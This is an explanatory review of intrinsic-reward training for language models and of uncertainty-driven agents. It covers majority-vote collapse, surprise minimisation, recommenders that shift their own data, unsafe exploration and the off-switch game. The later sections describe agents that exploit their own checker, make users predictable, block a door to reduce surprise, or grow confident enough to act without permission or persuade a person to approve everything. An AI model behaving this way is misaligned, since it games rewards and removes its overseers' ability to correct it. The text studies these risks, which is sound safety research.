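The token-entropy reward equals D(pₜ‖U) apart from a constant, so the first two rewards use the same divergence in opposite directions. With two possible tokens, raising the leading one's probability from 0.9 to 0.99 and then 0.999 raises D(pₜ‖U) from 0.53 bits to 0.92 and 0.99, close to its maximum of 1 bit. Self-certainty rises from 0.74 bits to 2.33 and 3.98. It has no maximum, so a model can always increase it by making unlikely tokens even less likely.

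A majority-vote reward doesn't depend on individual tokens, so a model can word its reasoning in many ways and still get the full reward. A variant called EMPO scores each answer by the share of samples with the same meaning, which turns the grouping by meaning used in semantic entropy into a training target.

The best-known majority-vote method is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues published in 2025. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 66.4% to 85.2%. Both figures are for the majority answer among 64 samples. After training, the model's single answers were more accurate on average than its majority answers had been before. But *Learning What to Practice* (2026) reports that another group saw gains followed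 by collapse in longer runs.

### The sharpening step

He and colleagues explain both the gains and the collapse with an objective that also appears in work on default policies:

E[r] − β D(π‖π₀)

Here β is the penalty for each nat of divergence from the reference model π₀. The solution again multiplies each output's probability by an exponential, exp(r/β), and rescales the results. With majority vote, r is 1 for outputs that end in the majority answer and 0 for the rest. If p is the total probability of that answer, one round changes it to

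p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), which is about 2.72 when β is 1. The table gives an example for a question with two possible answers.

| Round | Majority answer | Other answer | Entropy of the answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

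The calculation does not depend on which answer is correct, so entropy falls by the same amount whether the majority answer is right or wrong. Accuracy on this question rises from 60% to 97% if the majority answer is right and falls from 40% to 3% if it is wrong.

The KL penalty does not stop this process because the calculation resets the reference to the current model every round. With a fixed reference, the probability would settle at 0.80. Real training takes only one gradient step per round, so each round makes only part of the calculated change. He et al. prove that the probability of the majority answer still converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and every step strengthens it. They extend the argument to the other intrinsic rewards.

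The assumption that the majority never changes is doubtful for close questions. If the leading answer has a probability of 0.6 and the system takes nine samples, the other answer wins the vote 27% of the time. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three language models by majority vote on multiple-choice questions until one option reached a probability of 0.95. When two options started close together, chance in a few early votes often decided which one won. The initial leader won 68% of the time in sets of 64 questions trained together, compared with 83% when each question had its own copy of the model. The starting probabilities therefore do not fully determine which answer sharpening makes a model certain of.

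### Rise and fall

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open-weight model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on three mathematics competitions. At first, training on the model's majority-vote answers matched or beat training on the true answers. Later, the model's answers increasingly agreed with one another while its accuracy on the competitions fell.

The researchers then tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples for five intrinsic rewards. Accuracy rose and then fell with every reward, although the rewards failed in different ways. Accuracy eventually declined under nearly every setting. A run that combined the most stable settings still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

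| Reward | Typical failure |
|---|---|
| Probability of the whole output | Very short answers |
| Token entropy, or average log probability | Repetition |
| Self-certainty, or majority vote | Slow decline in accuracy |

Rewarding a model for the probability of its whole output favours short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Averaging over tokens removes this bias but rewards repetition. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens with 1 bit of entropy each. If the model adds 80 repeated tokens with 0.05 bits each, the average entropy falls to 0.24 bits, although the answer is no better.

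To see whether training corrects errors or entrenches them, He and colleagues also trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, with average log probability as the reward. The answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. In the other 22, the model became more certain of what it already preferred.

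The starting model also matters. With majority vote, Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a related model already trained on worked reasoning, more than 80% of rewards matched the true ones throughout the run. He et al. call collapse inevitable, but this run ended too early to show it.

They propose using the number of steps before collapse to predict how much a model would gain from training on true answers. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more. The test uses about a fifth of the computation of full training and, they say, needs no labels. But they define collapse as the point where the accuracy of the rewards falls below 1%, and measuring that accuracy requires the true answers.

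### When wrong votes do little harm

Training on small problem sets avoided the collapse. He et al. drew sets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO-17k and trained on each set for 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Performance stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and deteriorated with 512 or more. The model trained on 32 problems saw each one 600 times, compared with about 38 times for the model trained on 512, yet its outputs moved only about half as far from the original model, as measured by KL divergence. He et al. suggest that a model trained on a few problems adjusts to them without changing its general behaviour.

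Training on a small set of problems helped even when the set was badly chosen. When He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong, the model became certain of its wrong answers but still improved on two of the competitions. Training directly on 40 competition problems, with the answers withheld, also raised accuracy and did not cause a collapse. He and colleagues therefore consider brief training on a small test set a safe use of intrinsic rewards.

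Wilson and colleagues explain how training on wrong answers can help. Each step adds up the gradients from a batch of questions, and all of them change the same parameters. If the gradients from wrong answers to different questions point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel. A hundred unrelated gradients of length 1 have a combined length of about 10, while a hundred that point in the same direction have a combined length of 100.

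In five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, after correction for sampling noise, the gradient update from majority vote pointed in the same direction as the update from true answers, within the margin of error. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer. The combined update still raised the expected true reward on 82% of them, because the effect of the other questions in the batch outweighed that of each question's own wrong label.

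The cancellation fails when errors follow a common pattern. In one test, Wilson and colleagues reversed about 31% of the true rewards. The expected update kept its direction when they picked these rewards at random, but pointed slightly away from the correct direction when they picked them by response length. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also warns that correlated errors become a greater danger as feedback depends less on independent evidence.

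These results explain the early gains better than they predict the effects of longer training. After 20 training steps with majority-vote rewards, the majority answer of a 4-billion-parameter model was correct on 77.2% of MATH-500 problems, up from 74.7%. With rewards based on the true answers, it was correct on 84.5%. Errors from successive steps also accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

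### Why more problems can cause collapse

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation for the difference between small and large training sets. Suppose every question has two possible answers, + and −. Let z be the model's score (the log odds) for +, and p the probability of +. If the model samples three answers and rewards the majority, the average push on z is

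F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

F has the same sign as z, so it pushes the model towards the answer to which it already gives the highest probability, as entropy minimisation does in a classifier.

Suppose the model also has one parameter that shifts the scores of all questions together, such as a general bias towards +. If half the questions lean towards + and half towards −, with equal strength, their effects on this parameter cancel. But suppose chance raises every score by 0.1.

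| Scores before the shift | Push from questions leaning + | Push from questions leaning − | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.067 | −0.047 | 0.010 |
| 2 and −2 | 0.076 | −0.084 | −0.004 |

The bias grows in the first row and shrinks in the second. The boundary is a score of ±1.32, where the preferred answer has a probability of 0.79. Scores closer to zero are unstable.

Whether the model collapses depends on a race. With N questions, the parameters specific to one question receive only 1/N of the training signal, so the model takes N times as long to become sure of each answer. The shared parameter receives a signal from every question, so the bias grows at a rate that does not depend on N. More questions therefore give the bias more time to grow before the scores leave the unstable range. By then it has grown by a factor of e^Λ, where

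Λ = λ² N ln[F(1.32) / F(a)]

Here a is the initial size of the scores and λ measures how strongly the shared parameter affects them. If δ is the size of the initial bias, the model collapses when the number of questions exceeds about

N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F(1.32) / F(a)])

With λ = 0.1 and a = 0.5, the bias grows 1.9-fold with 128 questions, 14-fold with 512 and about 190-fold with 1,024. In Ding's simulations with these values, the critical number of questions was 536. With many more questions than that, the model eventually gave the same answer to every question, and its accuracy fell from 80% to 50% while its agreement with itself approached 100%. Starting from more confident scores of 1.1 raised the critical number to 8,740, and models that started above 1.32 never collapsed. This fits the finding of He and colleagues that base models with higher entropy collapse sooner. Their boundary,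 between 128 and 512 questions, is close to 536, but this is probably a coincidence, since nobody has measured λ in their model.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes the broader claim that majority vote and shared parameters inevitably lead to the same answer for every input. In Ding's model, this does not happen when the set of questions is small or answered confidently. *Don't Peek at the Answer* proposes blocking updates from the text of the final answer, so that the language model learns only from the reasoning before it.

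Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Given six digits, the network predicted whether the first three had a larger sum than the last three. An ordinary version collapsed more often when it trained on more problems or started with less confidence. A second version subtracted the score for the same digits with the halves swapped, which cancels any bias common to all inputs. This version collapsed only after Ding added a shared bias back in.

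This is good evidence that a shared bias can cause collapse, but the theory was less successful at predicting it. Forecasts based on the initial network were right in 71% of cases, no more often than a rule that always predicts collapse. They ranked networks by risk fairly well, but one network whose initial scores implied almost no risk collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test a pretrained language model. Hwang and colleagues did, and found that when a model is trained on questions together, they influence each other's answers, but they did not study collapse to a single answer.

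One remedy is to reward the entropy of the average answer in each batch, as some methods for classifiers do. Ding calculates that a weight above 0.5 removes the shared bias, and in the simulations this kept accuracy at the level that sharpening alone would give. In the Transformer, the reward stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network had learned a confident, balanced rule unrelated to the task. For example, a network that confidently answered + whenever the first digit was odd would maximise the mutual information between input and answer but be right only about half the time.

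### Code and outside checks

Majority vote is hard to use for code because two programs can do the same thing with different text. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore tested four certainty rewards, including token entropy and self-certainty. Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had remained stable in He and colleagues' majority-vote experiment. They trained it on 6,753 programming problems and compared the results with those from training on real software tests.

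The token-entropy reward raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, to 16.6% after 30 steps, while rewards based on real tests reached 15.4% after 100. Accuracy then levelled off or declined under all four certainty rewards, falling to 9.3% by step 200 under self-certainty. Responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, compared with about 5,300 under real tests. This happened even though all four certainty rewards average over tokens, which He et al. had suggested would probably reduce the bias towards brevity. Training also made the model more confident in both right and wrong programs, so its confidence became a worse guide to correctness.

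A small training set gave less protection here than in mathematics. On 279 problems the decline was slower, but accuracy still fell from 16% to 10% under self-certainty, while it stayed near 14% under token entropy. This does not conflict with the results of He et al., who used majority vote and tested no set between 128 and 512 problems. But a set of a few hundred problems is not necessarily safe.

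Jin and colleagues also tried rewarding certainty as a first stage before training on real tests. After 50 steps of self-certainty, 40 steps with real tests brought accuracy to 15.1%, about the same as real tests alone. After 105 steps of self-certainty, the same 40 steps brought it to only 12.0%. After 105 steps of token entropy, they brought it to 14.8%, so training on real tests largely reversed the damage from token entropy but not from self-certainty. The first stage never clearly improved the final result, although a short one could reduce the number of tests that need to be written.

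A reward from outside the model avoids the underlying problem, since a software test gives the same result however confident the model is. He and colleagues looked for a similar advantage in Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, because checking a solution is much easier than finding one. They used the model's judgments of its own solutions as the reward, which worked much better than an entropy reward. Around training step 200, the judgments became less accurate as the model exploited its own checker, but their accuracy then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising. A version trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

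The paper counts this as an external reward, although the model itself is the judge. The base model also succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking instruction. The experiment shows that a model's verdict can be a better reward than its certainty when checking is very easy. It is weaker evidence for tasks such as judging a long argument, where the model may repeat its original mistake when it checks.

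### Refusals and harmful requests

Majority vote can strengthen any common response, including a refusal. This matters for a deployed system that trains on the requests it receives, because some of those requests will be harmful. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics mixed with harmful requests from each of three collections in turn. They then measured how often the models complied with similar harmful requests.

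They conclude that training strengthens whichever behaviour already dominates. The evidence for this is strong for refusal. In 12 of the 15 combinations of model and collection, the model refused most requests at the start. After training, compliance fell further in 11 of those and did not change in the other. The evidence is weaker for compliance. Of the three models that initially complied with most requests in a collection, one went from 82% compliance to 94%, one barely changed, and one fell from 74% to zero.

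The difference may arise from how the program counted votes, since it took the last token of each response as the answer. Refusals tend to end in the same words, while harmful responses end in many different ways. If four of ten responses are identical refusals and the other six comply but all end differently, refusal wins the vote. Training therefore lowers the entropy of the extracted answers, and may favour the more uniform behaviour over the more common one.

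The models refused more often, but in all 15 combinations they gained less in mathematics than when they trained on mathematics alone. This happened even though Khattar and colleagues lengthened the training to keep the amount of mathematics the same. In 8 combinations, the model ended up worse at mathematics than before any training. Some models had started to use the same stock phrases for many different problems.

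Training on mathematics alone usually changed the models' compliance with harmful requests very little. When Khattar and colleagues mixed ordinary, harmless instructions into the mathematics, compliance rose in all five models, by 2 to 16 percentage points. They suggest that rewarding models for following instructions also made them more willing to follow harmful ones. An operator who checked safety only after training on mathematics could therefore miss the effect of training on users' ordinary requests.

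## Agents that change the world to reduce uncertainty

Suppose a warehouse robot predicts what its camera will show next, and its objective penalises surprising images. The robot can reduce the penalty by learning how people move around the warehouse, by parking in front of a blank wall, or by blocking the door so that nobody comes in. Its expected surprise has two parts:

E[−log q(o)] = H(o) + D(P‖q)

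Here o is the next image, P is its true distribution and q is the robot's prediction. Learning reduces only the divergence, while the wall and the blocked door reduce H(o), the entropy of the images. If a busy aisle shows eight equally likely scenes and the robot gives each a probability of 1/64, its surprise is 6 bits per image. Perfect learning lowers this to 3 bits, but the blank wall lowers it to zero.

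Entropy below usually means the entropy of observations or outcomes, but when an agent is rewarded for information, it means the entropy of the agent's beliefs. Risk usually means expected loss. In work on the destruction of agents, it means the probability of irreversible harm, and in work on foraging, it means the spread of the reward.

### The dark room

Parking in front of the wall is a version of the dark-room problem, an objection to theories that the mind's basic aim is to minimise errors in its predictions. In *The Dark Room Problem*, Sun and Firestone (2020) ask why an agent with that aim would ever leave a dark, silent room. Hunger is not an obvious reason because, as the philosopher Colin Klein points out, the hunger of someone who lies still is easy to predict, since it grows until the person dies.

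One reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes the entropy of states, H(S), from their entropy given a model m, H(S|m), and argues that evolution and experience have given most animals a model in which long stays in the dark are improbable. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat might have a different model. If the robot's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01, each dark moment has a surprise of 6.6 bits. If eight scenes outside share the other 0.99 equally, each has a surprise of 3.0 bits, so the robot leaves, even though the scenes outside are harder to predict.

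Here the prediction functions as a preference. Sun and Firestone object that this makes the theory either false or trivially true, because one could explain any behaviour by positing a prediction that the agent would behave that way. They compare such explanations to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky dismissed as empty in 1959. Engineers can largely ignore this objection because they choose the preferences themselves.

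A related worry does apply to adaptive systems. When an agent's prediction doesn't match the world, revising the prediction is often easier than acting to change the world. Suppose the robot's initial 0.01 probability of darkness has the weight of 100 past observations. After 900 moments in the dark, an ordinary update raises that probability to 0.90 and lowers the surprise of darkness to 0.15 bits, so the robot now prefers to stay in the dark. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply that some predictions about the body have a high precision from birth, which makes them hard to revise. The equivalent in a machine is to freeze the preferred distribution while the rest of the model learns.

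Van de Cruys and colleagues call such favourable predictions optimism. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent whose model expects darkness would be just as "optimistic" sitting in the dark.

Another reply appeals to curiosity. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curious Inferences* that an agent has to learn about the world to keep its prediction errors low in the long run, so it will leave the dark room even if its errors rise for a while. They describe the information gain in expected free energy as a natural result of the mathematics, but three of the four, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, had just argued elsewhere that it comes from how expected free energy is defined. The information gain also falls to zero everywhere once the agent has learned all it can about its surroundings, and then only its preferences can keep it out of the dark room.

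### The noisy television

Rewarding surprise instead of penalising it gets the agent out of the dark room but draws it to randomness it can't learn to predict. Suppose a television shows one of 16 pictures at random at each step, and a closed cabinet holds one of 16 equally likely objects. Opening the cabinet gives 4 bits of surprise once, while the television gives 4 bits at every step, so the agent keeps watching television. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put such a television in a simulated maze and found that it drastically slowed the learning of an agent rewarded for its own prediction errors.

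Rewarding information gain mostly solves the problem, because an agent that knows the television's pictures are random learns nothing about the television from the next one. An agent that doesn't yet know the odds still learns a little from each picture. For example, the first flip of a coin of completely unknown bias gives 0.279 bits of information about the bias. After 100 flips, the next flip gives only about 0.007 bits, although its surprise is still close to 1 bit if the coin is fair.

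The solution fails if the information is about something that keeps changing. If the agent has beliefs about which picture is on the screen *now*, every glance resolves 4 bits of uncertainty, and the information gain is as large as the surprise. An active inference agent that treats the current picture as a hidden state therefore has a reason to keep watching. A designer can avoid this by rewarding only information about lasting facts, such as the odds of each picture or which action is best.

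### Being paid for uncertainty it created

The example from Lauri and colleagues of a robot choosing between a fast and a slow move has the same cause. When a robot repeatedly moves and then takes a reading, its average information gain adds up to

total information gain = initial entropy − final entropy + entropy added by the moves

When a robot is rewarded for reducing its uncertainty about a fixed fact, its moves add no entropy, so its total reward cannot exceed the initial entropy. But if its moves make its position less certain, it can earn more reward each time it resolves the new uncertainty.

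An ordinary position sensor provides more bits of information when the robot is more uncertain. Suppose the errors have standard deviations of 10 centimetres for the sensor, 10 for a slow move and 40 for a fast move. If the errors are normally distributed, the robot settles into the following cycle.

| | Slow moves | Fast moves |
|---|---|---|
| Position error before each reading | 12.7 cm | 41.2 cm |
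| Position error after each reading | 7.9 cm | 9.7 cm |
| Information gain per reading | 0.69 bits | 2.08 bits |

A reward for information gain is three times as large for the fast moves as for the slow ones, although the fast moves leave the robot less sure of its position. Lauri and colleagues' conclusion that information gain favours the fast move therefore holds for a sensor like this one. Under their penalty on remaining uncertainty, the slow moves score better than the fast ones, but staying at the charging dock scores better still, so the task reward has to be large enough to get the robot moving.

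### What control requires

An agent that can act on its surroundings may not need to avoid unpredictable things. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 Good Regulator theorem concerns a regulator that observes a system and chooses an action. The system and the action together determine an outcome. If the regulator makes the outcome's entropy as low as possible and has no unnecessary randomness, its action must be a fixed function of the system's state.

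*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to regulators that see only part of the system and to outcomes that depend partly on chance. A regulator that randomises between two actions mixes their outcome distributions. The entropy of a mixture is at least the weighted average of the entropies of its parts, so always taking one of the two actions does at least as well. By the same argument, a good regulator takes the same action after any two observations that imply the same probabilities for the system's state.

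Conant and Ashby's theorem supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that a good regulator must be a model of its system. It restricts how the regulator behaves, not what is inside it, and in some systems the best regulator always takes the same action. In the discussion of the generalised version, a reader objects that a thermostat controls a room without modelling it, and that low entropy does not specify a target. For example, a room that is always at 35°C has zero entropy, while one that is at 20°C or 21°C with equal probability has 1 bit.

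Minimum entropy also requires the same outcome in every situation. A delivery robot that brings customers what they ordered produces varied outcomes. If it brought everyone a box of screws, the outcome entropy would be zero.

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd showed in 2004 how much information such control requires. If X is the initial state and A is the action, then

fall in entropy ≤ largest fall possible without observing X + I(X;A)

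Suppose a switch is equally likely to be up or down, and a robot can flip it or leave it alone. Without looking, the robot cannot make the final position any more predictable. If it has a camera that reads the switch correctly 90% of the time and tries to leave the switch down, the entropy of the final position falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. This reduction of 0.531 bits equals the information that the robot's action carries about the switch's initial position. A robot that tried to leave the switch up would reduce the entropy by the same amount.

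If the robot also has a lever that forces the switch down, it can remove the full bit of uncertainty about the switch's position without looking. Control therefore requires information only when no available action forces the same result from every starting state. Similarly, blocking the warehouse door makes the aisle predictable even if the robot knows nothing about who was coming in or why.

### Training agents to minimise surprise

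*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) used low surprise as a training reward. The agent alternates between learning a probability model, which measures how surprising a situation is, and improving its policy to reach more predictable situations. Without any task reward, agents learned to play Tetris and Doom, keep a simulated humanoid from falling, and escape enemies in a maze.

The dark room was less of a problem in these tests because the surroundings were unstable. Blocks keep falling in Tetris, so an agent that does nothing soon faces a new situation, and keeping the board orderly is a good way to keep it predictable. But if the agent could pause the game, doing so would satisfy the objective better than any skilful play.

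*Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added a reward for low surprise to the usual reward of a simulated energy-pricing agent. The best weight on the added reward was about 0.12, and energy use became more consistent than with the usual reward alone. The agent made its surroundings more predictable by influencing consumers' energy use.

### Learners that shift their own data

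A system can have an incentive to make people predictable even if its objective has no explicit entropy term. The expected surprise of a prediction includes the entropy of the observations, H(o), so a learner whose predictions affect its future data can reduce its loss by making that data less varied. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender that designers judge by how well it predicts users' clicks. The recommender can improve by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. Krueger et al. call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

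In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with a mean of zero. The intended prediction is zero for both, but predicting more than 0.5 for the second number removes all variation from the first at the next step. If both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1, always predicting zero for both gives an expected squared loss of 2 per step, while always predicting zero for the first and just over 0.5 for the second reduces it to about 1.25.

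Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never used their predictions to make later data easier to predict. They often did when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. Gradient descent reduces only the loss on the current prediction, but the selection step also favours learners whose earlier predictions made the current data easier to predict.

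The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Defecting raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next one by 1. An agent designed to care only about the current reward should always defect, which would show that it has no reason to influence the future. Population-based training often produced agents that cooperated. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, also did so in three of five runs, without any selection step. The Q-learning agent usually repeated its last action, so it tended to cooperate just after it had cooperated, and it wrongly credited the new action with the benefit of the old one. Setting the weight on future rewards to zero is therefore not always enough to make a system short-sighted.

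Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much the top article interested them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps, which reduced the entropy of the user types to zero.

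The researchers built these shifts into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't show that real recommenders change people in this way. It does show that changing the training method can increase the shift even when the measure of performance stays the same. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, population-based training caused more shift only when accuracy was above 60%.

The proposed remedy is to move learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner makes its data easier to predict, the next one gets the benefit. This reduced unwanted behaviour to close to normal levels in most of the simple tests, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and selection was frequent. It did not work well in the news simulation.

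### Exploration that cannot be undone

An agent that explores to gain information may do something it cannot reverse. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that, in some environments, an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. Asymptotic optimality, a standard definition of success, requires the agent to end up doing as well as possible from wherever it finds itself, in any environment a computer program could describe. A trapped agent can meet this requirement because none of its available actions would do better.

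The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever. If the agent stopped trying some course of action, it could fail in an environment that matches everything it has seen so far but where one more attempt leads to perfect reward from then on. The definition requires success in that environment too, so the agent must keep trying everything, including actions that could destroy it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000.

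The only other possibility is that destruction becomes inaccessible, so the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities with at least some fixed chance of causing it. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could destroy itself unless it had lost much of its normal ability to act. The theorem concerns an unlimited lifetime and doesn't predict when either result will occur.

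Exploring to maximise information gain does not protect an agent. BayesExp and Inq, two of the three asymptotically optimal agents that the paper reviews, explore this way, and the conclusion applies to all three even without the assumption about perfect reward.

An agent that weighs the value of information against the reward lost by exploring can avoid this fate, because it can stop exploring before it has tried everything. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing before some unknown time and 1 afterwards. There is a 50% chance that the better reward never comes. Trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the reward will never come rises to 99%, and another attempt is worth at most 0.455. The agent then keeps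 choosing the safe action and may never get the better reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal.

### Pessimism and asking for help

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes a pessimistic agent. The agent builds a set of world models, adding the most probable first until their total probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across these models.

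Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. A new route is worth 0.9, 0.1 and 0 under them, while the familiar route is worth 0.5 under all three. The new route has the higher expected value, 0.655. But if β is 0.9, the agent keeps the first two models and values the new route at 0.1, so it takes the familiar one. If β is 0.6, it keeps only the first model and takes the new route.

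Cohen and Hutter prove that, for an event in a suitable class, a high enough β makes the agent very unlikely ever to be the first to cause it. The designers do not have to specify the event in advance. This caution would also prevent beneficial discoveries, so the agent sometimes lets a mentor, such as a trusted person, choose its action. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The method requires too much computation to use directly.

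Cohen and colleagues had designed a similar agent, Mentee, which leaves all its exploration to a mentor and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. They tested it in a simulated 10-by-10 grid with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee let the mentor act on 6.7% of its steps and got more reward than the mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents. Its exploration is safe, but Mentee can still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it wrongly believes that a dangerous action is harmless.

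Asking for help also gets around what Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and an agent on its own cannot find out which is which without risking permanently low reward. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) addressed how an agent could avoid irreparable harm, and the 2025 paper extended this work to agents that also have to earn reward.

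Their agent consults a mentor in unfamiliar situations and applies what it learns to similar ones. They prove that the average loss relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both approach zero, even with infinitely many possible situations and no chance to start again. The proof assumes that the agent can measure how similar two situations are and that advice about one situation is a good guide to similar ones.

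Progress can be extremely slow when situations differ in many ways. The bound on total loss grows with the number of steps T as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions in which situations vary. Ignoring constants, the bound on average loss per step falls to 0.1 after 10,000 steps when n is 1, but only after 10²² steps when n is 10.

### When seeking information lowers risk

*Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (Barendregt, Gold and colleagues, 2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It simulates an animal that repeatedly decides which of two patches has more food. At each of ten time steps, the animal can either take an observation that is right 75% of the time or choose a patch and gain or lose 100 points. The better patch may change after each choice. The paper compares a strategy that maximises expected reward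 with one that maximises the reduction in the entropy of the animal's beliefs.

The reward-seeking strategy earned more on average, by about a quarter to a third of the reward for one correct choice. The information-seeking strategy gave steadier results, with a higher ratio of average reward to standard deviation across a broad range of conditions. But a higher ratio isn't always better. A strategy that averages 10 points with a standard deviation of 5 has a higher ratio than one that averages 30 with a standard deviation of 20, yet the second usually earns more.

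The finding is consistent with the theorem about destroyed agents, which concerns agents whose exploration can lead to irreversible harm. In the simulation, observing a patch takes the animal only time, the worst result of a choice is the loss of 100 points, and nothing the animal tries can end the simulation or make later rewards impossible. Seeking information can therefore make an agent's results steadier when the informative actions are harmless or have reversible effects. A system that has to learn where exploration can cause irreversible harm needs a limit on harm, as in constrained exploration, or help from someone who already knows the danger.

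### Uncertainty about the goal

An agent may also be uncertain about what people want it to do. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell showed in 2016 that this kind of uncertainty can make an agent safer. In their off-switch game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person, U, it does not know. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or wait and let the person decide. If the person allows the action exactly when U is positive, waiting is worth

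E[max(U, 0)]

which is never less than the value of acting, E[U], or of switching off.

Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth 10 and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6, so the robot gains 4 by leaving the off switch in the person's hands. If it becomes 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9, so the gain from waiting falls to 0.1. At complete certainty, the gain is zero. Waiting is valuable because the person's decision gives the robot information, and that information is worth less as the robot becomes more certain.

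The robot's incentive to defer can disappear sooner if people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, the robot does better by waiting only while it is less than 95% confident that the action is good. Above that, it considers itself more reliable than the person and expects to do better by acting without permission.

Having a robot wait for permission only when it is uncertain is a problem if its confidence is unjustified. Test-time adaptation and intrinsic rewards can make a model more certain without new evidence. If this raises the robot's confidence from 60% to 99%, the robot stops waiting for permission, even though the action is just as likely to be harmful. Rewarding the robot for information about people's goals also gradually removes its reason to defer, even when it learns those goals correctly.

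The robot could also become certain by changing the person. Krueger and colleagues warn that a system learning from human feedback may improve its measured performance by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. If the robot persuaded the person to approve of everything it proposed, it could predict every decision about the off switch, and waiting for permission would no longer protect anyone.
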